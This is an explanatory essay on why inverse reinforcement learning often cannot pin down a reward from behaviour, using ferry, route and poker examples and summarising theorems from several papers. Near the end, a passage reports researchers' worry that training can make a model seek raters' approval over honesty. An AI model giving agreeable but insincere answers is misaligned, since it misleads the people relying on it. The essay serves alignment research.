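The direct route is worth 5 in every case. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward gives the café route the same total as the original reward, so no number of observed trips could distinguish the two rewards. On longer routes, the credits and repayments cancel in the same way at every intermediate stop. If the destination has a potential of zero, only the starting point's potential remains, and it changes the value of every route by the same amount.

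Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that it preserves the best policies, and that any other added term may change them unless we know more about the environment. Engineers can therefore use it to add rewards for progress without changing the goal. It also means that infinitely many rewards fit the data equally well when we try to infer a reward from behaviour.

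The cancellation depends on γ. If an engineer puts the shaped reward into a planner with γ = 0.85, the value of the café route rises to 8.7 and the planner stops for coffee, although the driver would still go directly at that discount factor. With a potential of −100, a planner with a higher discount factor, such as γ = 0.95, would overvalue the café route instead. The size of the error is the potential times the change in γ, so a large enough potential can reverse the choice however small the change is. This can happen even if the roads stay the same, because the driver and the planner may discount at different rates.

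### Outcome redistribution

A person choosing an action with several possible outcomes does not know which one will occur, so their choice depends only on the action's average reward. Outcome redistribution, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, changes the rewards of individual outcomes while keeping that average the same.

Suppose a ferry docks at a north pier or a south pier with equal probability. A passenger values each landing at 1, so the ferry is worth 1, and a bridge nearby is worth 5 for certain. An inferred reward of 101 for the north pier and −99 for the south pier gives the ferry the same average:

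0.5 × 101 + 0.5 × (−99) = 1

Both rewards favour the bridge. If the passenger follows the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, both also predict that the passenger will take the ferry about 2% of the time, so even a million crossings would not help to choose between them.

Now suppose the tide shifts and the probability of the north pier rises to 0.55. The inferred value of the ferry becomes

0.55 × 101 + 0.45 × (−99) = 11

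An agent using the inferred reward takes the ferry because 11 is more than 5. The ferry's true value is still 1, so the agent's regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy, is 4. If the north pier's probability had fallen to 0.45 instead, the ferry's inferred value would have been −9. The agent would then have correctly chosen the option worth 5, but it would have wrongly rejected the ferry if the alternative were truly worth zero.

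The error is the gap between the two inferred rewards (200) times the change in probability (0.05). If the probability changed by only 0.001, a gap of more than 4,000 would make the ferry look better than the bridge. Rewards with such a gap fit the original crossings as well as the true reward does.

Outcome redistribution also covers outcomes that never occur. If the ferry never docks at a third pier during training, the reward for landing there can be any number. The missing lava in the IRD example is similar, except that the robot there never entered a lava cell by any action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results from small tables of states to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. It finds that, with a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and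 changes to the reward for events that never happen under the expert's policy.

### Why a small change can remove the guarantee

Theorem 52 in Skalse and Abate's paper generalises the ferry example. It covers all three standard behavioural models, and any other model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by outcome redistribution. For these models, if the new dynamics differ from the training dynamics in even one state, the inferred reward may have different best policies from the true reward. Observing the person's policy perfectly does not prevent this.

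Theorem 53 concerns how wrong the inferred reward can be. Skalse and Abate compare two rewards by removing differences due to shaping and redistribution, rescaling what is left to a standard size, and taking half the distance between the results. The resulting measure is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1, its maximum, when they rank them in opposite orders. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, up to constant factors, so a large value means some choice of policies would lead to high regret.

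Under the conditions of Theorem 52, the worst-case distance in the new environment is 1, whatever behaviour the person showed in training. Even slightly different dynamics allow the largest possible disagreement, because the feasible set is unbounded. In the ferry example, replacing 101 and −99 with 1,000,002 and −1,000,000 would keep the average at 1, but after almost any change in the probabilities, those two numbers would outweigh everything else in the reward.

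Theorems 54 and 55 give the same two results for a change in the discount factor. They apply to models that potential shaping leaves unchanged, again including the standard three, and they require at least one state in which different actions lead to different futures. Without such a state, the agent could never give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later, so the discount factor would not affect its choices.

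Skalse and Abate illustrate the result on dynamics with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way, and the grid wraps around at the edges. They describe two rewards that both average 1 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 for going up or down. Without slipping, one reward favours going right and the other favours going left.

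Such a pair is easy to construct. One reward assigns 1 to any move that ends further right, straight or diagonal. The other assigns −1 to the straight move right and 2 to each of the two diagonal moves right, so the three also average 1. In both, moves left get the opposite sign and straight moves up or down get 0. Without slipping, only straight moves occur, and on those the two rewards are exact opposites.

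Although the paper is about IRL, Theorem 52 also applies to IRD when the candidate rewards are unrestricted. The IRD formula depends on the true reward only through V, the average true reward that each possible proxy earns in training. Outcome redistribution leaves every V unchanged. Potential shaping adds the same amount to every V, and that amount cancels between the numerator and denominator. A written reward therefore can't separate these alternatives any better than a demonstration can. In practice, IRD excludes many of them by restricting rewards to weighted sums of features. For example, a robot whose features do not distinguish the piers could never infer rewards of 101 and −99.

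### A guarantee for nearby dynamics

An obvious objection is that these are worst cases over every possible reward function. Few people would propose that a passenger values one pier at 101 and the other at −99. If we exclude such extreme rewards, a small change in the dynamics should do only limited damage.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this in their Theorem 3.11. An agent learns a reward from one expert in one environment and then uses it under different dynamics. The theorem limits the agent's loss, measured by the true reward plus the same bonus for randomness that the expert receives:

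loss ≤ (2 ÷ η) × the larger of (2 × ε ÷ σ) and (D² × sin²θ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε (epsilon) is how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the inferred reward, in the training environment
- D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the method considers
- θ (theta) is an angle that measures how much the two sets of dynamics differ
- η (eta) and σ (sigma) are positive constants that depend on the environment, the allowed rewards and the randomness bonus

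The term with ε comes from imperfect data, and better demonstrations can shrink it. The term with D and θ comes from the move to new dynamics and remains even when the data are perfect. If the dynamics stay the same, θ is zero and only the ε term is left.

The angle θ comes from potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the outcome, so the shaping term for an action must use the average potential of the possible next states. That average depends on the dynamics, so each environment has its own set of harmless shaping terms. θ is the largest angle between the sets for the training and new environments. When these sets nearly coincide, a shaping term that was harmless in training is almost harmless in the new environment.

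The theorem requires the set of possible rewards to be bounded and the discount factor to stay the same. The expert must give every action some probability in every state. Every policy must also visit every state with a minimum frequency, which a designer can ensure by sometimes starting the task in each state. The theorem also requires a smoothness condition, which the usual entropy bonus satisfies. The expert can be imperfect, which only adds an error term.

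### Which assumptions make the difference

Skalse and Abate's theorems also cover the maximum causal entropy model, in which the expert has a nonzero chance of taking every action, so the expert's randomness doesn't explain why the two papers reach such different conclusions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do need this randomness for their proof, and they expect similar guarantees to be difficult without it unless one restricts the rewards in some other way.

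The error in the ferry example can still appear one step later if the reward depends only on the state and action, even though taking the ferry then has one reward instead of two. Suppose the inferred reward is 100 points too high for every action at the north pier and 100 points too low for every action at the south pier. If the ferry is equally likely to reach either pier, these errors cancel on average, so the passenger still chooses the bridge as often as before. (If other routes also lead to the piers, shaping adjusts their rewards to compensate.) When the north pier's probability rises to 0.55, the errors raise the ferry's expected return by 10 points times the discount factor.

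The restriction also rules out some plausible true rewards. If someone pays a courier 10 for a parcel that arrives intact and −8 for one that arrives broken, and the two outcomes are equally likely, the courier earns 1 per parcel on average. A state-action reward would record only that average. When the chance of an intact delivery rises to 55%, the true average becomes 1.9 but the recorded value stays at 1. As Skalse and Abate note, replacing outcome rewards with their average is safe only for one particular set of dynamics. The designer can often avoid this problem by attaching the payment to the state in which the parcel has arrived, so that the planner computes the new average.

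The most important assumption is that the rewards are bounded. Suppose that in the original ferry example no outcome is worth more than 10 or less than −10. The most unequal rewards that still average 1 are then 10 for one pier and −8 for the other. If the north pier is worth 10 and its probability rises to 0.55, the ferry's inferred value rises from 1 to only 1.9, and the agent still takes the bridge. A larger bound allows a larger error. Without a bound, D in Theorem 3.11 is infinite and there is no guarantee, as expected from Skalse and Abate's results.

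The two papers also measure error differently. If the bridge were worth 1.5 instead of 5, the bounded reward would still send the agent to the ferry, and the agent would lose 0.5. Skalse and Abate's distance rescales rewards before comparing them, so this error counts as a complete reversal of the agent's only choice. Theorem 3.11 limits the size of the loss, and 0.5 is small if rewards range from −10 to 10. A bounded reward set can therefore keep the losses from mistakes small without preventing the mistakes. Exact transfer is a stronger requirement. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that learning from one expert cannot guarantee it, even for a small neighbourhood of dynamics, unless the reward has fewer free dimensions.

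"Nearby" can also be a narrow range. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the sine of θ is at most

γ ÷ (1 − γ) × √(number of states ÷ number of actions) × size of the change in dynamics

With γ = 0.9, 100 states and four actions, the multiplier is 9 × 5 = 45. A sine never exceeds 1, so the formula places no limit on the angle once the change is larger than about 0.02. Moving five percentage points of probability from one pier to the other is a change of about 0.07. The true angle may be much smaller than the formula allows, and an engineer who knows both sets of dynamics can calculate it directly. But the other constants can also be unfavourable. With the usual entropy bonus, the paper's lower bound on σ shrinks exponentially as 1 ÷ (1 − γ) grows, so an expert who plans far ahead may have to be extremely close to optimal under the inferred reward for the theorem to guarantee much. Schlaginhaufen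 and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open how far one could tighten them.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) treat transfer as a matter of degree in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ask how strongly the best policy responds to a small change in each part of the reward. If the response is strong, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that part, but a weak response means the learner needs many more. If there is no response, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help. An inferred reward transfers when the parts that matter in the new environment are mostly ones that demonstrations in the training environment revealed. Demonstrations under other dynamics can reveal more of them.

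The similarity of two environments is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether an inferred reward will transfer. A new town may have an entirely different map but require only the trade-offs that a driver's old commute revealed. The ferry's timetable and route did not change, yet a shift of five percentage points was enough to mislead an agent with an extreme reward. A limit on rewards would have prevented that mistake, but the crossings cannot determine the limit, because rewards of 101 and −99 explain them exactly as well as rewards of 1 and 1.

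## Do simpler rewards or better models of people remove the ambiguity?

If behaviour cannot determine a limit on rewards, the learner has to assume one or make a different assumption. The most familiar alternative is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For the ten trips on the riverside road, it favours a reward for speed over one that gives a bonus on ten particular dates, which is much longer because it has to list them. But a reward for few traffic lights or for the view is as short as a reward for speed, so the rule doesn't distinguish between the three. It can also favour a wrong reward. If the driver cares about both speed and the view, the true reward has two terms, while several one-term rewards explain the same trips.

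The razor helps even less when the learner also has to work out how well people pursue what they want.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a "planner". A planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. It plays the same role as a behavioural model, except that the learner has to infer it along with the reward. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person if the planner, given that reward, returns the person's policy.

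The learner in this argument knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever the reward is. More environments can shrink the feasible set of the previous section, but they don't help here because the learner already knows everything the person would do. Limiting the size of rewards doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann already keep all rewards between −1 and 1.

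Four of the compatible pairs show how wrong the split can go:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and takes the riverside road anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
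| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Hates every action they take |
| The negation of a sensible planner | The negation of a sensible reward | Wants slow journeys, and plans skilfully to avoid them |

An agent that adopted the first reward would have no reason to do anything in particular. The second would make it copy the driver, including the missed turnings, and the last two would make it work against the driver. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent chooses, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

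### Why simplicity does not exclude the absurd pairs

Results of this kind usually disappear once the learner favours simple hypotheses. To check whether this one does, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair gives the policy as soon as the planner is applied to the reward. That takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
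2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table. The greedy pair's reward, for example, is "run the policy, and return 1 if it picks this action".
3. Those three pairs are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be.

The fourth pair is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so its program is only slightly longer. If a learner halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit of program, the two pairs start out almost equally probable. They stay that way because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

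Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could have a one-symbol command for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function, have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the ones programmers use would qualify.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair takes much longer to describe than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one well-known anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains every offer but not how much of each offer is a mistake. Judgements about that differ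 between cultures and individuals, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. The sensible pair would then need information that the policy does not contain. This seems plausible, but the negated pair is enough to defeat the razor without it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length changes little. Requiring only the reward to be simple favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while requiring only the planner to be simple favors the greedy planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would still let a learner use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

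### What normative assumptions would add

People still routinely attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out both pairs in which the driver works against their own goals.

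The greedy pair is harder to rule out. It is consistent even with perfect rationality, because a driver who wants to do exactly what they do earns the maximum reward at every step. Ruling it out requires an assumption about the reward, such as that people care about where they end up and not about the actions themselves.

A poker example shows how much these assumptions matter. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

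Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how Alice makes her decision. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money, and if she estimates them from Bob's manner, she wants Bob. This works only if the learner knows which part of her reasoning is the estimate, which is easy for a program with labelled variables and hard for a brain. In practice we would watch Alice play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but we would still interpret her play using assumptions that people already share.

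The usual behavioural models, in which people choose the best option or mostly choose better ones, are also strong normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker assumptions will be enough when combined with plenty of data. Until someone finds them, a designer must choose what to assume about the reward and the person, and needs to know what happens if those assumptions are wrong.

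### Few features and weighted sums

The oldest way to restrict the reward is to require it to be a weighted sum of a few features. The learner then has to estimate only a handful of weights instead of searching an unlimited space of rewards, so a moderate amount of data is enough. If the date is not one of the features, the learner cannot express the ten-dates reward.

The restriction fails when something that matters is missing from the list. Suppose a driver avoids roads with schools, the feature list has no entry for schools, and every school in the driver's town is on a residential road. The learner will infer a penalty on residential roads that fits the trips extremely well, and nothing in those trips will reveal the mistake. In a town with schools on the main roads, the planner will then send the driver past them. A weighted sum also can't express a preference that depends on a combination,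 such as valuing the view only in daylight, unless someone adds the combination as a separate feature.

Neural networks can learn from raw measurements, so they don't need a hand-written list. But they need many more demonstrations, because with only a few they tend to learn coincidental patterns.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A different restriction keeps the reward as flexible as a neural network but lets it depend only on the agent's state, not its action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used this restriction in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method alternates between training a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's and training the agent to fool the classifier. The reward comes from a function inside the classifier.

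Fu and colleagues show that without the restriction, the function converges to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. This is a graded version of the greedy pair's reward, since it is highest for the actions the expert took most often. It reproduces the expert's behaviour in the training environment and continues to reward the same actions after the environment changes.

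Their remedy is to split the function in two:

learned function = g(s) + γ × h(s′) − h(s)

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the part of the function that depends on the training dynamics. The method then keeps g, which depends only on the state, as the reward.

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's noisy policy equals the true reward plus a constant, and so works under any dynamics. The proof requires that the true reward also depend only on the state. It further requires that chains of linked states connect every state to every other, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state.

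The theorem as stated also covers random dynamics, but its proof works only if each action has only one possible outcome. The ferry from the previous section is a counterexample, because errors of +100 at one pier and −100 at the other depend only on the state and still cancel. The linking condition holds there if passengers can either wait at the terminal or leave and later return.

Exact cancellation of this kind should be rare in practice, which may be why the method did well in tests with random dynamics. In environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The unrestricted version learned a shaped reward, and under new dynamics it did only slightly better than acting at random.

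Two harder tests gave similar results. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the state-only reward led the agent to the goal consistently. With the other methods, it took the old path, which was now blocked. In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs. The inferred reward transferred, but the robot scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by a robot trained on the true reward. A robot that reused a policy imitating the original gait scored −59.

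Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task with a simulated two-legged cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840, about the same as the expert. A possible reason is that a state-only reward cannot penalize effort, which depends on the action.

If the true reward depends on actions, a learner limited to state-only rewards has to assign the penalty to the places where those actions lead. For example, a driver who dislikes left turns might take a detour on her commute to avoid turning left into Mill Street. A state-only reward fits this detour by making Mill Street itself unattractive. The planner then avoids Mill Street on every journey, including those where the driver could enter it by turning right.

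### Asking people which features matter

A person can also say what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers represent the positions and rotations in the scene. A language model uses the instruction to mark each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises the reward network if its output changes. This trains the network to ignore those numbers, but the penalty is soft, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can override a wrong mark.

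This softness was important when the marks came from a language model. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero instead did poorly, because one wrong mark permanently deletes information. Masked IRL was up to 15% better at picking the preferred of two movements than a network that received the instruction as an ordinary input, and that network needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

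Instructions can be ambiguous too. When the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes what the person was avoiding. Its proposals included the right instruction 76% of the time. Replacing the vague instructions with the clarified ones raised the share of marked numbers that were truly relevant from 53% to 71%, but the marks also missed slightly more of the relevant numbers. Missing a relevant number is more dangerous than marking an irrelevant one, because the network then learns to ignore something the person cares about.

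Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. Regret was 45% lower than with the ordinary network when a language model supplied the marks, and 59% lower with perfect marks. They measured regret by using each reward to choose the best movement from a fixed set of test movements, which is an easier test than a free search.

The gains are still substantial, and they come from information in the instruction that the demonstrations lacked. The instruction is evidence about the reward only if we assume that people name what they care about, which is a mild normative assumption. The method also cannot mark something that is missing from the 19 numbers. In the simulations, every true preference was a combination of five features that those numbers determine, so the learner could always represent the true reward.

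### How wrong models of people mislead the learner

Restricting the reward does not determine how a person's reward leads to their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe three things a learner can misunderstand about a person: which actions were available, what the person knew, and what long-term plans they had.

A learner that misjudges what people know can misread what they want. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a learner with no model of forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting it. Mistakes about actions can be subtler. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the learner has to decide whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. A program that merely labels actions in a video will make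 that decision without anyone having considered it.

Steinhardt and Evans worked out one case numerically. A person has nine days to finish a tedious paper, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never, so each day of waiting suggests that the paper isn't worth the effort. A learner that assumed rational choice plus random noise was very confident after six days that the person didn't care about the paper. On the last day the person wrote it, and the learner's estimate moved back to about where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A second learner, which allowed that people might give extra weight to immediate effort, never became confident that the person didn't care.

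Long plans cause a further problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict them all, but a small error in its account of the plan may push its accuracy below 99%, and a learner that selects for predictive accuracy will then choose the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the details of how people work to reveal the goal, but they note that simple word-sequence models long predicted text better than models built on grammar, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

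### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how large such errors have to be before they matter. For the noisy models, they find that the learner can assume any noise level, however wrong, and still rank all policies correctly.

This is because the noisy-choice formula depends only on β times the value of each option, so a person with β = 2 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large. A learner that wrongly assumes the first person has β = 1 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which doesn't change how the options rank. The error would matter if the agent had to weigh the inferred reward against something else, such as a monetary cost, or if the noise varied. For example, if a driver is careful by day and careless at night, a learner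 with a single β will infer that the driver's preferences weaken at night.

The models are robust to almost no other errors. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or the dynamics the person has in mind, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can reach at least 0.5 on the previous section's scale from 0 to 1. The worst cases resemble the café and ferry examples. Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have exactly the right value.

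Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. If two options differ in reward by 0.001 and β = 1, a person picks the better one 50.025% of the time. If the preference were reversed, they would pick that same option 49.975% of the time. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet it would take millions of choices to tell them apart, and any slight flaw in the behavioural model could make the wrong one fit better. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness.

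Confusing these two options loses only 0.001 each time, but the distance measure ignores the size of the stakes, so it scores the confusion as a total reversal. The loss becomes serious when differences that were tiny in training become large elsewhere.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative theorem. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, and they argue that real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

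Their positive theorem describes a reward by a list of parameters and limits the average error:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence between the assumed and the true behaviour

The divergence is an average over the states the person visits, and c is a constant described below. If the theorem applies, a better model of people guarantees a smaller upper bound on the error in the reward.

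It has two conditions. First, exactly one reward must fit the data best, which sets aside the problem of the feasible set. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, everywhere and by at least the amount c. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. The condition must also hold in every state. If none of the routes from some junction has a toll, the driver's choice there doesn't depend on the toll weight, so the condition fails.

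Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence itself when the learner has the wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3. The divergence between two noisy choosers this similar would normally be far smaller, so the bound shows that the error cannot grow without limit but gives little idea of its actual size.

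Hong and colleagues simulated people in three grid environments who underestimated the role of chance or gave too little weight to the future. Small differences between the assumed model and these people's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to a policy trained to imitate these players.

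In each of these environments the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so several rewards were unlikely to fit equally well. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in more and more of the imitated human policy. A psychologist's improvements to a model of people might not approach the truth as directly.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that the distance between parameters can be misleading. For example, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but rank all options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid their own worst cases, provided the restricted class still contains the true reward. The two papers are therefore compatible. A roughly correct model of people can be good enough when the reward has a few well-chosen parameters,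 but if the reward is unrestricted, no imperfect model gives a guarantee, however accurate it is.

Improving the behavioural model is still worthwhile in either case. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data, with separate steps for the model and the reward, and reported significant practical difficulties.

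### Whether overfitting is the main obstacle

Some alignment researchers think overfitting is a minor problem for large neural networks. Training tends to find simple functions even when a network is big enough to memorise its data, a tendency known as simplicity bias. This helps explain why such networks usually do well on new inputs. A modern network is therefore unlikely to learn anything like the ten-dates reward, or to infer the wrong goals for its trainers because of a few odd examples.

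These researchers worry instead that the training signal rewards the wrong thing. If human raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a model whose goal is approval will score higher than one whose goal is honesty, even on the training data. The trainers may not notice, because the best-scoring behaviour is also the one they like best.

They also expect mistakes about goals to last longer than mistakes about facts. A route planner with a wrong map will eventually reach a dead end and can then correct the map. A planner that wrongly values the view will reach the harbour road as planned. Nothing on the road will show that the driver wanted speed, so the driver has to correct the planner. A more capable planner will be better at fixing its map, but that gives it no reason to change what it values.

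The argument for simpler rewards is convincing for noise but less so for features that coincide in training, because the wrong feature is often as simple as the right one. For the feeding robot, the signed difference in position was no more complicated than the distance to the mouth, so a preference for simplicity would not have kept the spoon from going behind the patient's head.

Favoring simpler rewards does not protect against systematic errors by raters. "Prefer the agreeable answer" is a short rule, and each new comparison with the same bias supports it. A learner can discount the bias only if something other than the comparisons indicates that it is a mistake and not part of what the raters want.

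## How far do more varied environments help?

If one environment leaves many rewards possible, an obvious remedy is to watch the same person in another. The true reward explains their behaviour in both environments, so it must belong to both feasible sets. A reward that fits their behaviour in the first environment by coincidence will usually fail to fit it in the second.

Take the ferry passenger again. With the two piers equally likely, the crossings reveal only that landing is worth 1 on average, so rewards of 101 and −99 fit as well as 1 and 1. Now suppose we also watch the passenger after the tide has shifted and the north pier's probability is 0.55. The passenger still takes the ferry about 2% of the time, so with the bridge worth 5, the ferry must still be worth 1. That gives two equations:

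0.5 × north + 0.5 × south = 1

0.55 × north + 0.45 × south = 1

The only solution is 1 for each pier. The extreme reward fails because it predicts that the passenger would now take the ferry on more than 99% of trips.

### When two experts are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much a single expert leaves open. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a reward that depends on the state and action has 400 values. The expert's policy gives four probabilities in each state, but they add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. The other 100 remain free, one for each state. For an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, every reward that fits has the form

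reward(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, and v(s) is the total the expert can expect from state s onwards. Cao and colleagues prove that v can take any values, and that each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that fits the expert's behaviour. This is the freedom that potential shaping describes.

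A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics gives a second version of the formula, with its own π and v. Both versions must equal the same reward. Setting them equal gives one equation for each state and action, or 400 equations for 200 unknown values of v. Cao and colleagues show that two experts determine the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough, but their test for "enough" is difficult to apply. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can check:

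rank of the equations = 2 × (number of states) − 1

The rank is the number of equations that do not follow from the others. With 100 states it must be 199, one less than the number of unknowns, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour in a task with no end. This condition is also sufficient.

Ordinary environments seem to meet this requirement easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair met it. So did two versions of a ten-by-ten grid, one in which the agent's moves were random 20% of the time and one in which they were random 40% of the time. Two experts with different discount factors were also enough on the same grid. The two experts can be the same person at different times, if the conditions have changed but the person's preferences have not.

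Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which is one that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. Adding ten points to the reward for every rainy minute doesn't change which routes the experts would take, because no route changes the weather. The extra points do no harm as long as the agent cannot affect the weather either. Extra points of this kind would matter for an agent with more influence than the experts had, such as a trading program large enough to move a market that its human teachers could not.

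But an agent may not need the exact reward. Two environments "generalise" to a third if every reward that fits the experts in both leads to the best policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The wind is exogenous, so no number of experts could identify the reward. But after four experts, each facing a different mix of winds, further experts did not narrow down the reward, and the recovered reward led to the best policy under winds that none of the experts had faced.

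Restricting the reward to a few features also helps here. In a standard economic model, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The behavior of two experts gave 552 independent equations, but the rank condition requires 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, including sales and investment, the same two experts were enough to determine the weights exactly.

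### A reversed reward that nearly fits

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much can go wrong without that assumption. Their Example 3.3 has two states, which we can picture as a cold room and a warm room. The expert earns 1 for every step in the warm room and 0 in the cold room, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the usual randomness bonus. Suppose a learner infers the exact opposite, a reward of −1 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one:

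| Environment | What the actions do | What the expert does | What the reversed reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing. The next room is cold with probability 0.75 | Acts at random | Acting at random |
| Second | The next room is cold with probability 0.25, or 0.26 after one particular action in the cold room | Avoids that action 50.2% of the time | Avoiding it 49.8% of the time |
| Third | In the cold room, one action stays and the other leads to the warm room for good | Leaves with probability 79% | Leaving with probability 4% |

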